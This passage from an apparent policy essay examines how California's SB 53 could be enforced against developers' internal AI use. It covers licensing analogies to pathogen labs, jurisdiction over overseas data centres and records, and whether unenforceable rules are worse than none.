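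Routine inspections are good at finding lasting conditions, such as a missing manual or an unqualified director, but much worse at finding a single event or a hidden room. The skipped AI review is mostly a lasting condition. If 3,000 engineers still have access to the model in June and no signed review exists, an inspector with the permission list can find the breach three months later. A single weekend with monitoring off is more like the infection in Texas, and an inspector would need a log or a witness to find it.

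### Whether a model can be licensed like a pathogen

Anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them, and bacteria present a similar problem because they reproduce. A laboratory can list its pathogens and lock them in a freezer, but it may not notice a small theft. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI linked the spores to a flask at an Army laboratory. GAO found that someone could have taken liquid from the flask and replaced it with water. Counting errors alone could have hidden a loss of 5%, and even a tiny sample could grow into a dangerous quantity. Pathogen licensing therefore has to control rooms and people as well as stock. Weights may be easier to guard in one respect, since a server can record every time someone reads or copies them.

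The speed at which AI models change is a bigger problem. The Select Agent Program approved 960 changes to registrations in 2024, about four per organisation, and 551 of them changed an existing research aim or its supporting documents. If each retraining needed approval, a developer that retrains a model every day would need 365 approvals a year for that model alone. New applications can take far longer to process than a model stays useful. In 2024 the programme reviewed 15, including two from 2019, and approved one of those two.

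A workable AI licence would therefore have to set limits within which the developer could change a model freely. It might let the model serve up to 200 users and access code, but not start training runs. The developer could then retrain the model daily and would need new permission only to exceed a limit.

The size of AI data centres makes them easier for a licensing authority to detect. At 10 megawatts per 10,000 chips, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs about 100 megawatts, too much to draw unnoticed in a warehouse like the one in Reedley. An authority could also get involved before construction. British officials helped with the design of new high-containment laboratories before the law required anyone to consult them, and they told GAO that this had been extremely helpful. Officials who learned of a planned data centre could ask its owner to build in tamper-evident logs, which is easier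 than adding them later.

Like totals of power and computing, the size of a data centre can't show whether the centre is serving customers or running unreviewed agents.

### What a licence for internal use would attach to

| The licence covers | Closest laboratory equivalent | Effect on the skipped review |
|---|---|---|
| A data centre | Registered rooms | Very little, since the rollout can use chips the state already knows about |
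| Individual staff | People the FBI has checked | The head of research could lose the right to grant access |
| A model's wider use | Experiments that need prior approval | The rollout is unlawful without a permit |
| The company | A CLIA certificate | The state could suspend all the company's internal use |

A permit for wider use fits the problem best. To prove a breach, the state would need the access log and its own list of permits. It wouldn't have to interpret the company's framework, find the committee's minutes or show that the model was dangerous. An official could also approve an application in days if the state required only a signed review and a working access log.

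If the state also had to decide whether the model was safe, approval would be much harder. CLIA inspectors can compare a blood test result with a known answer, but no accepted test shows that a model won't deceive its developer. Officials might approve everything, or delay useful models for months out of caution. After an accident, the developer could point out that the state had approved the model, and officials who had signed the permit might be reluctant to investigate.

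Licensing the company would add a stronger sanction, because the state could suspend the licence. Texas A&M's suspension had lasted nearly eight months when the university offered its $1 million. If the early rollout was worth $6 million a week to the developer, losing the model for that long would cost it about $200 million, compared with SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. A state might hesitate to impose a suspension that severe, but it could suspend one model, as the Select Agent Program can suspend part of a registration.

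Licensing does less to help the state discover a breach. A developer could still give 3,000 engineers a model without a permit and tell nobody. But anyone can look up a clinical laboratory's certificate, and the state could similarly require developers to show each internal model's permit on the screen where staff log in. Any of the engineers could then see that a permit was missing, without having read the framework or knowing whether the committee had met.

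## Internal AI work run in other countries

The 3,000 engineers who log in to an unreviewed model may all work in San Francisco while the model runs on computers in Abu Dhabi. Whether a regulator can do anything about it may depend on four places:

- where the company is incorporated or has its headquarters
- where the staff who direct the model work
- where the computers are
- where any harm occurs

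OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco but are incorporated in Delaware. An agent that one of their engineers starts from home could run in a data center in the Persian Gulf region and damage a hospital's network in Alabama.

A law's reach depends on whether it applies where a model is trained or where it is offered. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, contrasts two European approaches. The copyright law that applies to training is mainly that of the country where the training happens, while the AI Act covers any model available to users in the EU. A company that moves its training to the Gulf may therefore avoid European copyright law, but it still has to follow the AI Act if it offers the finished model in the EU.

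### Where each law applies

California's SB 53 has no territorial clause, and its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention where the company trains its models. Operations performed in Abu Dhabi count towards the computing threshold, and the victims of a catastrophic risk could live anywhere.

California's courts nevertheless presume that state laws don't govern conduct elsewhere unless the legislature intended them to. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), instructors from other states sued Oracle, then based in California, over unpaid overtime. The state's Supreme Court held that the Unfair Competition Law didn't cover their work outside California. Oracle had decided in California how to classify them, but that decision wasn't unlawful without the failure to pay them.

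By the same reasoning, a court would ask where the developer violated its framework. If the safety committee was supposed to meet in San Francisco and didn't, the violation happened there, wherever the model runs. The state would have a much weaker case if the developer had also moved the committee and the engineers to Dubai.

New York's RAISE Act, in the State Senate's text, applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Kwon and Casper consider this a significant limitation. MultiState notes that the limitation could help the act survive a constitutional challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, which limits states' power to interfere with commerce elsewhere. The US Supreme Court made such challenges harder in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from pigs raised in other states.

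The New York limit applies to each model separately. A developer may have to register because its chatbot operates in New York, while a second model trained and run entirely in the Gulf stays outside the Act. The Act doesn't define "operating", so it is unclear whether a model running on chips in Abu Dhabi operates partly in New York when an engineer in Manhattan directs it. New York would have a stronger argument that it does if the model also edited files on a computer in the state. The New York State Senate's disclosure rules require a developer to list its headquarters and its New York offices but not its data centres, although the state's new office could add a question about data centres to the form.

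Under Article 2, whether the EU AI Act applies depends on where a model reaches the market or a system goes into use, and the provider can be based anywhere. For internal systems, the important phrase is "own use in the Union". Pistillo cites the EU's guide to its product rules, under which a product goes into service when the end user first uses it within the EU. This suggests that where the users are matters more than where the computers are. Staff in Dublin who use a model in Abu Dhabi would probably be using it in the Union. Staff in San Francisco who use a model in Finland might not be.

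The Act may also apply if people in the EU use a system's output or depend on an internal model. How far it covers unreleased models is in dispute, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the Commission's guidelines as non-binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### A Californian company with a model in Abu Dhabi

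Suppose the developer trained its new model in Abu Dhabi and runs it there. Its headquarters, safety committee and all 3,000 engineers are in California. Nobody outside the company can use the new model, but the developer sells an older chatbot worldwide.

| Authority | Does its law on internal use cover the new model? | Could it get the logs? |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | Yes | Yes, with a subpoena to the company |
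| New York's Attorney General | No, unless some development or operation takes place in New York | Only under another law, such as consumer protection |
| European Commission | Probably not, unless the EU uses its output or depends on it | Only if they help it judge whether the chatbot complies |
| Emirati authorities | They have no role in enforcing SB 53 | Possibly, under Emirati law |

For California, this case differs little from one where the computers are in Nevada. The developer would probably keep its access logs and the committee's minutes in California, where the people are. The Gulf site would hold job schedules, chip readings and power data, which an investigator would need mainly to check whether the developer had run a model it hadn't listed.

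Moving people matters more than moving computers. If 40 of the engineers worked in Manhattan, New York could argue that the model operated partly there. If they worked in Dublin, the Commission could argue that the company had put an AI system into service for its own use in the EU.

The hardest case for California is a Gulf subsidiary that trains and uses a model with local staff. The subsidiary would meet SB 53's revenue test, which counts affiliates' revenue, but a court might find that none of the relevant conduct took place in California. If the parent company trained the model and then gave it to the subsidiary, the state and the company could also dispute whether the transfer was internal use or a release, because SB 53 doesn't define "third party".

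### Enforcing a rule outside its territory

A legislature can often make rules about conduct abroad, but its officials can't enforce them there without the other country's consent. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in the *Lotus* case in 1927. California's Attorney General could sue a company over its conduct at a data centre in Abu Dhabi, but couldn't send an investigator there without Emirati permission.

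California may not need that permission to act against a Californian company. A San Francisco judge with the power to grant injunctions can order the company's managers to stop using a model abroad, and punish them for contempt if they refuse. In *Steele v. Bulova Watch* (1952), a case against a Texan who sold watches falsely marked "Bulova" in Mexico City, the US Supreme Court confirmed that courts can give such orders to someone within their jurisdiction. California can also collect a fine from the company's American assets without a foreign court's help.

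A company with no local assets is much harder to punish. Clearview AI, an American company, collects photos of faces from the internet for its facial recognition service. The French, Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined it €20 million, and in September 2024 the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million. Clearview had no office in the EU and denied that EU privacy law applied to it. The Dutch authority complained that the earlier fines did not seem to have changed its conduct.

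American courts are unlikely to collect such fines for European regulators. California's statute on recognising foreign money judgments, for example, excludes fines and penalties. The Commission would face the same problem with a developer that sold nothing in Europe and had no assets there. It has much more influence over the best-known developers, which have European customers and subsidiaries.

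### Demands for records kept abroad

An investigator with authority over a company can usually demand its records wherever it keeps them. The Alabama Attorney General's subpoena to OpenAI covers relevant documents in the company's "possession, custody, or control", regardless of location. It also defines OpenAI to include its parent companies, subsidiaries and affiliates. If OpenAI refused to comply, Alabama would need a court with jurisdiction over the company. California could find one more easily because OpenAI is based in San Francisco.

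The word "control" matters when another firm runs the data centre. The federal appeals court that covers California holds that a company controls a document only if the company has a legal right to obtain it on demand. In *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999), the court refused to make an American accounting firm produce documents held by its Swiss affiliate, because the American firm had no such right. State courts don't have to follow this test, but a developer could use it to argue that a Gulf operator's job records are beyond its control. A regulator could prevent that argument by requiring developers to secure a right to these records in every computing contract.

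If an American cloud company runs the computers, investigators may also be able to use the CLOUD Act. Congress passed it in 2018, after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Dublin. It requires providers of communications and cloud services to produce data under their control even if they store it abroad. Officials still need a warrant, court order or subpoena under existing law. With a subpoena alone, they can generally get account details such as the customer's name, session times and means of payment. Those details might reveal a large undeclared user of computing, but they wouldn't prove that a developer skipped a review. Investigators can't use the Act against an Emirati operator outside American jurisdiction.

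A company may reply that foreign law forbids it to disclose the records. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law of this kind did not stop an American court from ordering disclosure. Judges weigh how important the documents are, how specific the request is, where the information originated, whether there is another way to get it, and what interests each country has at stake. In *Richmark* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld a penalty of $10,000 a day against a Chinese company that had cited China's secrecy laws. A court would probably be more willing to order a company to disclose the dates on which staff gained access to one model than to hand over everything on a server.

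How serious the conflict is depends on the country:

- The UAE's criminal code punishes people who reveal secrets entrusted to them at work, but makes an exception if the person concerned consents. An American court might order the developer to consent to the release of its own logs, as courts have done to obtain foreign bank records.
- EU privacy law restricts the transfer of personal data in response to a foreign authority's demand. A daily count of a model's users would avoid much of this problem, because it doesn't identify anyone.
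- China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement without official approval. SB 53's wording could cover a large Chinese developer, but California would struggle to prove a breach or collect a fine if the company had no records or assets in the United States.

Article 54 of the EU's AI Act makes foreign companies easier to contact by requiring them to appoint a local representative before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative keeps the model's technical documentation for ten years and answers the AI Office's requests. If the representative has reason to believe that the company is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

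A company that never places a model on the EU market doesn't need a representative. The developer in the example would need one because it sells a chatbot in the EU, but the required documentation would describe the chatbot. The representative would have no reason to hold access logs for the unreleased model in Abu Dhabi.

### Developers' data centres abroad

The most prominent overseas project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, UAE. The American and Emirati presidents attended its unveiling in May 2025. The first part of the campus is a 1-gigawatt data centre, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The Emirati company G42 leads the construction, and the partners said that OpenAI and Oracle would operate the 1-gigawatt site, known as Stargate UAE.

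In September 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report that the UAE was replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites after Iran had named the campus as a target. By early December, two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026).

Based on the chip figures used earlier, 200 megawatts would power about 200,000 chips, which could reach the 10^26 threshold in about two weeks. A developer could therefore train a model large enough to fall under SB 53 without using any chips in the United States.

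Other developers have computing capacity abroad or plan to. xAI and the Saudi company Humain announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia in November 2025. OpenAI announced projects in Norway and Britain the same year, though these may not become working sites. Google and Meta have run their own data centres in Europe and Asia for years.

The federal government has more influence over the Gulf sites than California does, because the sites depend on American chips that need export licences. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Foreign data centres can also apply for general approval to receive chips under a programme created in 2024, if they accept conditions including on-site reviews by American officials.

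These arrangements are meant mainly to keep China and other restricted users from getting chips or access to them. An official reviewing a site for that purpose would want to know where the chips were and who was using them, but would have little reason to ask whether a committee in San Francisco had met. California also has no automatic right to see what federal officials find.

A federal agreement could even limit what California learns. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. If such a contract required secrecy about a Gulf site, the developer might use it to justify leaving details out of its quarterly summary. A local operator's employees at the site would also be poor substitutes for official inspectors, because SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover them.

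Splitting the Abu Dhabi campus into several sites would slow inspections, and an attack could destroy the only copy of a site's logs. California could rely less on both the buildings and the Emirati government by requiring developers to copy their overseas access and job logs to headquarters every day.

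## The argument that unenforceable rules are worse than none

If California can rarely detect a skipped review, prove it and punish it enough to matter, the state might seem better off without the rule. The full argument for that conclusion has five premises:

1. Breaches will go undetected, so careless companies will ignore the rule.
2. Scrupulous companies will follow it and bear costs that their rivals avoid.
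3. The public and officials will wrongly believe that the rule protects them.
4. A law that people see others ignore weakens respect for law in general.
5. A weak rule takes the place of a better one.

An unenforceable rule may be worse than no rule if breaches go undetected, its costs fall unequally, it gives false reassurance, or it reduces respect for the law. A rule that displaces a better one is worse than that alternative, even if it does some good.

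Critics of AI rules tend to make one or two of these claims at a time. The physicist Steven Koonin comes closer than most to making the whole argument. In *Regulating AI Development* (2026), he warns that attempts at comprehensive control will "impose costs on compliant actors, and produce the illusion of safety without substance". But he is criticizing rules meant to stop the world from developing more capable AI. He would require developers operating in the United States to keep detailed internal records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents, open to a government body, which is more than California's SB 53 requires.

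### Undetected breaches and obedience without punishment

New York City's law on automated hiring tools shows what can happen when nobody can check compliance. Since July 2023, employers that use certain tools have had to commission a yearly audit for race and gender bias and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits. The other employers may have broken the law, but they may also have used no such tool or decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. Employers largely make that decision themselves, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer that published no audit has broken the law.

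Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators suspect discrimination. Employers with worse results may have published nothing. California faces a similar problem when a developer's summary omits an internal model, so the claim that many breaches will go undetected seems right.

Some companies may follow a rule even if it can't be enforced. *On the Expressive Function of Law* (Sunstein, 1996) explores how the statement a law makes can change social norms, apart from any punishment. The legal scholar Richard McAdams proposes two other ways law can work without sanctions, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?* A law can help people coordinate, as a one-way sign does even if no police officer is watching. It can also convey information, such as lawmakers' belief that an activity is dangerous.

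The coordination effect is probably weak for internal AI use, because a developer that skips a review may get ahead of its rivals, whereas a driver who ignores a one-way sign may hit an oncoming car. The information effect is more plausible. A head of research who considered the review a formality might take it more seriously once a legislature required it.

Studies of compulsory voting show how people respond to a law with little or no penalty. Four Swiss cantons abolished a legal duty to vote that they had enforced with fines of mostly a dollar or less. *Is there an expressive function of Law?* (Funk, 2004) found that turnout in national elections then fell by 6 to 10 percentage points on average, though the effect in Zurich was not significant. Funk attributes the fall to the loss of the duty rather than the fine, because postal voting, which saved people much more than a dollar's worth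 of trouble, had no significant effect on turnout. The University of Georgia's *‘Toothless’ compulsory voting can increase voter turnout* reports that a 2015 law in the Indian state of Karnataka, which made voting compulsory with no penalty, raised turnout in village elections by 6.5 to 14 points.

Other Swiss evidence suggests the opposite. Vaud and Ticino both made voting compulsory in the 1920s, but only Vaud fined non-voters. The fine was two francs, more than a metalworker earned in an hour. *The Participation Gap* (Hangartner and Schmid, 2010) found that turnout rose only in Vaud. Bechtel, Hangartner and Schmid concluded that voters adapt quickly to changes in the cost of not voting.

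People also obey tax law more than the risk of punishment explains. The US Internal Revenue Service audits well under 1% of individual returns, yet Americans pay about 85% of their taxes voluntarily and on time. If audits caught one evader in 100 and each had to pay the tax plus a 75% penalty, evading $1,000 in tax would cost only $17.50 on average.

But much of this honesty depends on employers and banks reporting people's income to the tax authority. The agency estimates that Americans misreport about 1% of their wages, but 55% of the income that nobody else reports. No outsider reports a developer's internal use, so the tax evidence gives defenders of the rule less support than it seems to.

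People differ widely in how well they obey rules when nobody can punish them. United Nations diplomats in New York were once immune from the city's parking fines. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) found that diplomats from Norway and Sweden had left no tickets unpaid, while those from a few countries had averaged more than 100 unpaid tickets a year each. When the city gained the power to take away diplomatic number plates in 2002, unpaid violations fell by about 98%.

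Legal scholars disagree about how common this unforced obedience is. Frederick Schauer doubts that it explains much. The economist Eric Rasmusen, who reviewed Schauer's book alongside McAdams's, concludes that coercion seems to dominate, though a considerable part of law serves other purposes. Nadler (2017) argues that people's response to a law also depends on the groups they belong to. A legal duty to carry out safety reviews may reinforce the views of AI researchers who see such reviews as part of good engineering, but it may achieve very little among those who see them as bureaucracy.

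Whether people obey a rule also depends on whether they expect others to obey it. In a laboratory experiment, Tyran and Feld found that people obeyed a rule backed by only a mild sanction if they had accepted it in a vote, because the vote led them to expect that others would obey. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, which may make the company more inclined to follow it. But OpenAI opposed the law, and neither company can see whether the other is skipping reviews.

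A legal duty can also help careful people inside a company. A compliance officer who objects to giving 3,000 engineers an unreviewed model can argue that the rollout would break state law as well as being unwise, and an engineer who reports it has some protection from being fired. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) studied diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces. Making particular staff or committees responsible for results increased diversity among managers more than training did. That suggests a law would achieve more by requiring a named person to oversee reviews than by requiring a course on AI safety.

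### Costs for companies that comply

To follow SB 53, a company must do paperwork and accept delays. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue can easily afford the paperwork, but delays can be expensive. The developer in the earlier example would give up about $50 million by waiting eight weeks for its safety committee, while a rival that skipped its own review would avoid such a loss.

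Koonin makes this argument about countries. He expects democracies to comply openly with an international agreement and authoritarian states to treat it as optional, so the agreement would restrain the countries that worry him least. Two companies in San Francisco differ much less, because both answer to the same Attorney General and staff at either could report a breach.

Several developers had promised safety reviews before any law required them. Making the reviews compulsory adds little burden for a company that would have held them anyway. The burden falls mainly on companies that would otherwise have skipped them, and the law is meant to make those companies hold reviews.

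The objection is more serious if careful companies lose customers and researchers to careless ones. Over several years, companies that skip reviews could end up running a larger share of the most capable models. Careful companies could also respond by promising less in their frameworks.

### False reassurance and symbolic compliance

Governor Newsom made the best-known claim of false reassurance about an AI safety bill when he vetoed SB 1047. In the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. His objection was not about enforcement. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that also concentrates on very large models.

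Other critics make the claim about particular parts of AI regulation. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments to SB 53 left its whistleblower protections narrower than they look. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators wrongly assume standard tests can establish that an AI system is safe, as crash tests do for cars. On that view, even a company that passed every required test might give the public false comfort.

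Official reassurance has done harm before. From the late 1960s, the US Federal Trade Commission oversaw machine tests of the tar in cigarettes, and tobacco companies advertised the results. People who switched to "light" brands inhaled more deeply or blocked the ventilation holes with their fingers, so they took in much more tar than the machines had measured. Many switched instead of giving up smoking. The commission withdrew its support for the test in 2008.

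The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how companies can create a similar impression with offices and procedures. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left open what an employer had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, Edelman (1992) described how employers responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices and written policies. This practice, known as symbolic compliance, showed attention to the law whether or not it changed who got hired. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that judges came to treat such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

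SB 53 leaves room for the same thing. A developer could set up a safety committee that approves every rollout it reviews, and describe the committee in an impressive framework. A judge unsure what "extensive" use meant might be inclined to trust a company with such a committee. An official could test whether the committee was more than a symbol by asking how often it had delayed or refused a rollout.

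Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show mathematically how one company's reliance on another's legal duty can reduce safety. In their model, one company builds a general-purpose AI system and a second adapts it for customers. Each can pay to make it safer, and they share the revenue. A simple case using their formulas works as follows:

- Each unit of safety brings in 4 units of revenue, which the companies split equally. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.
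- Without regulation, each company adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2. The builder earns 4 and spends 1, for a profit of 3.
- A regulator then requires the second company to bring the product up to at least 1.8. The builder can now add nothing, because the second company must do all the work.
- Safety falls to 1.8, while the builder's profit rises to 3.6.

The rule backfires because the required level is slightly below what the companies would have chosen anyway. Laufer and colleagues find that safety can improve and both companies can be better off if the regulator sets suitable standards for each.

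This result gives only limited support to the argument against unenforceable rules. The model assumes strict penalties for non-compliance, so a "weak" rule is one with a low standard that companies obey. The result also depends on there being two companies, whereas a developer using its own AI model is both builder and user.

False reassurance increases risk only if someone acts on it, for example if a legislator drops a stronger bill or a customer stops asking questions. There is little sign of that in California so far. Newsom himself said SB 53 "does a little, not enough", as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out when criticizing the law. The Hugging Face break-in then drew attention to the law's narrow reporting duty, which reassured few people.

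SB 53's ban on false statements also lets the state punish some false reassurance, although older consumer-protection laws already cover much of it. But a company has to publish a framework before anyone can compare its conduct with its promises.

### Respect for the law

The claim that ignored laws weaken respect for law is much older than AI. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. The last is a mismatch between the rules a government announces and how its officials apply them. People who can't rely on officials to follow the published rules have less reason to follow the rules themselves.

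Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, is the usual example. After visiting the United States in 1921, Albert Einstein said that nothing did more to destroy respect for government than passing laws it couldn't enforce. Yet *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered to 60–70%. A widely broken law can still change behaviour, although this one also created a large criminal trade.

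An experiment in the Dutch city of Groningen offers more direct evidence that one ignored rule can weaken another. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, put two signs on a fence. One banned locking bicycles to it, and the other told people to use a different entrance. When bicycles were locked to the fence, 82% of people ignored the entrance sign, compared with 27% when none were.

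The public cannot see a skipped AI review the way people in Groningen could see the bicycles, so a skipped review can hardly weaken public respect for law unless it comes to light. The damage would be greatest inside the company, where staff who see managers ignore one safety rule may take the others less seriously.

Two of the argument's premises are in tension, because people who know that companies ignore a rule are unlikely to feel protected by it. The rule could cause cynicism in one group, such as engineers, and false reassurance in another, such as the public, but a critic can't count both effects in full for the same people.

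### Whether a weak rule blocks a better one

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that early policy choices can create lasting "path dependencies". Companies build their procedures around the first rules and officials learn to administer them, which makes changing course harder. Americans for Responsible Innovation raises this worry about Congress. California can amend its law fairly easily, but updating a federal law can take years, so Congress "could lock in a standard" that soon becomes outdated.

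Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that came before SB 53. It would have made developers submit safety plans to the Attorney General, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut models down, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry also weakened SB 53. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the earlier one.

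In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) replies to opponents of SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act. One of their objections was that state governments had too few resources to enforce such laws well. Salib accepts that this may be true, but points out that every regulator has limited resources. He thinks critics often draw the wrong conclusion from a law's faults, because rejecting an imperfect law makes sense only if they can describe a better one and have reason to expect that a legislature will offer it.

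Events have mostly supported him. SB 53 took effect fifteen months after the veto of SB 1047 and was weaker than the vetoed bill. Congress still has not passed a comparable law.

SB 53 has not stopped California from considering stronger rules. Moses lists two later laws, one creating a voluntary system of approved auditors and the other a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither requires developers to undergo an audit, as de Boer also stresses in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. Newsom's September 2026 order asked agencies for recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors placed inside companies, and wider incident reporting. SB 53 didn't prevent that order, though it may deserve little credit for it, since the order followed the Hugging Face break-in.

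The risk is greater at the federal level. According to Koonin, the White House urged Congress in March 2026 to set a uniform national standard. If Congress copied SB 53 and barred states from going further, a weak rule would block better ones, including the audits that Illinois now requires.

Defenders of SB 53 reply that it can lead to better rules by producing evidence. In the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that acting too early may entrench bad policy, while waiting leaves people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to learn enough to write better laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

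How much California learns depends on what the companies tell it, and Moses complains that their risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important incidents. Lawmakers who relied on such reports could write worse rules with more confidence. SB 53 apparently didn't require OpenAI to report the event that did most to prompt new proposals in 2026. Still, officials who read the summaries every quarter will at least learn which questions to ask, and someone who helped write the Carnegie report now works at the office that receives the summaries.

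### An example with five developers

A rule can be worse than an alternative without being worse than no rule. Suppose five developers each create 10 units of risk a year. Under a weak rule, three comply and halve their risk, while two ignore the rule. Under a better-enforced alternative, all five cut their risk by 40%.

| | Three scrupulous developers | Two careless developers | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
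| No rule | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Weak rule | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Alternative | 18 | 12 | 30 |

The weak rule removes 15 units of risk even though two companies ignore it completely. It is worse than no rule only if its side effects, such as false reassurance, add more than 15 units. If those effects fell entirely on the two careless developers, their combined risk would have to rise by more than 75%, from 20 units to over 35.

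The margin depends on how many companies comply. If only one complied, the rule would remove 5 units, and a small amount of false reassurance could cancel that benefit. The argument therefore depends heavily on evidence about whether rules are obeyed without punishment.

Even if it has no side effects, the weak rule leaves risk 5 units higher than the better law would. But rejecting the weak rule doesn't guarantee the better law. If rejection leads to the better law with probability q and to no law otherwise, the expected risk is 50 − 20q. That is lower than the weak rule's 35 only if q is above 75%.

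The better law might also still pass later if the weak rule is adopted. If the chance of that is 20%, the expected risk with the weak rule falls to 34, and rejecting the rule makes sense only if q is above 80%. Opponents would have to believe that the weak rule cuts the chance of a better law from more than 80% to 20%.

Delay also matters. Over five years, the weak rule would leave 175 units of risk. Even if lawmakers were certain to pass the alternative, waiting 15 months for it would leave just as much risk, and waiting longer would leave more.

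Adding up the developers' risks may be misleading. If a catastrophe is most likely to come from the most careless company, the weak rule achieves almost nothing, because the two companies that ignore it are as dangerous as before. The alternative would cut the risk from each of them from 10 units to 6. This is a good reason to prefer enforcement that reaches every developer, but it doesn't make the weak rule worse than no rule.

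### How to test the premises

All five premises make claims that researchers could at least partly test.

| Premise | Possible test | Result that would support the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches go undetected | Compare what auditors in Illinois find with what the same companies told California | Auditors find many breaches that California missed |
| Scrupulous companies bear the costs | Compare how quickly developers with strict and loose frameworks roll out models internally | Strict developers are slower and lose staff or customers to the others |
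| False reassurance | Tell a random half of survey respondents about SB 53, then ask everyone whether AI needs more regulation | People who heard about the law want less regulation |
| Respect for law | Ask developers' staff anonymously which breaches they have seen and which safety rules they would ignore | Staff who have seen unpunished breaches would ignore more rules |
| A weak rule blocks a better one | Follow AI bills in states with and without a law like SB 53 | States with such a law pass fewer strong ones later |

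The survey on false reassurance would be the easiest to run. If 70% of people normally wanted more regulation, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 65%. They could tell a third group about the law and also that nobody audits compliance. If support for regulation fell in the group that heard only about the law but not in the third group, officials could reduce false reassurance by explaining the law's limits.

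The other tests would give less certain answers. There are only about a dozen frontier developers, and strict ones may differ from loose ones in many other ways. States that pass a first AI law are probably more interested in passing a second, which could hide any blocking effect.

Some of the disagreement would remain whatever the tests found. It may seem unfair that a rule burdens honest companies while their rivals ignore it, even if the rule reduces total risk. Fuller's objection is also partly moral, since he thought a government owes it to its citizens to apply the rules it has announced. Sunstein would judge the same law by its results, and thinks a legislature should not pass a law with bad consequences even if it makes a noble statement.
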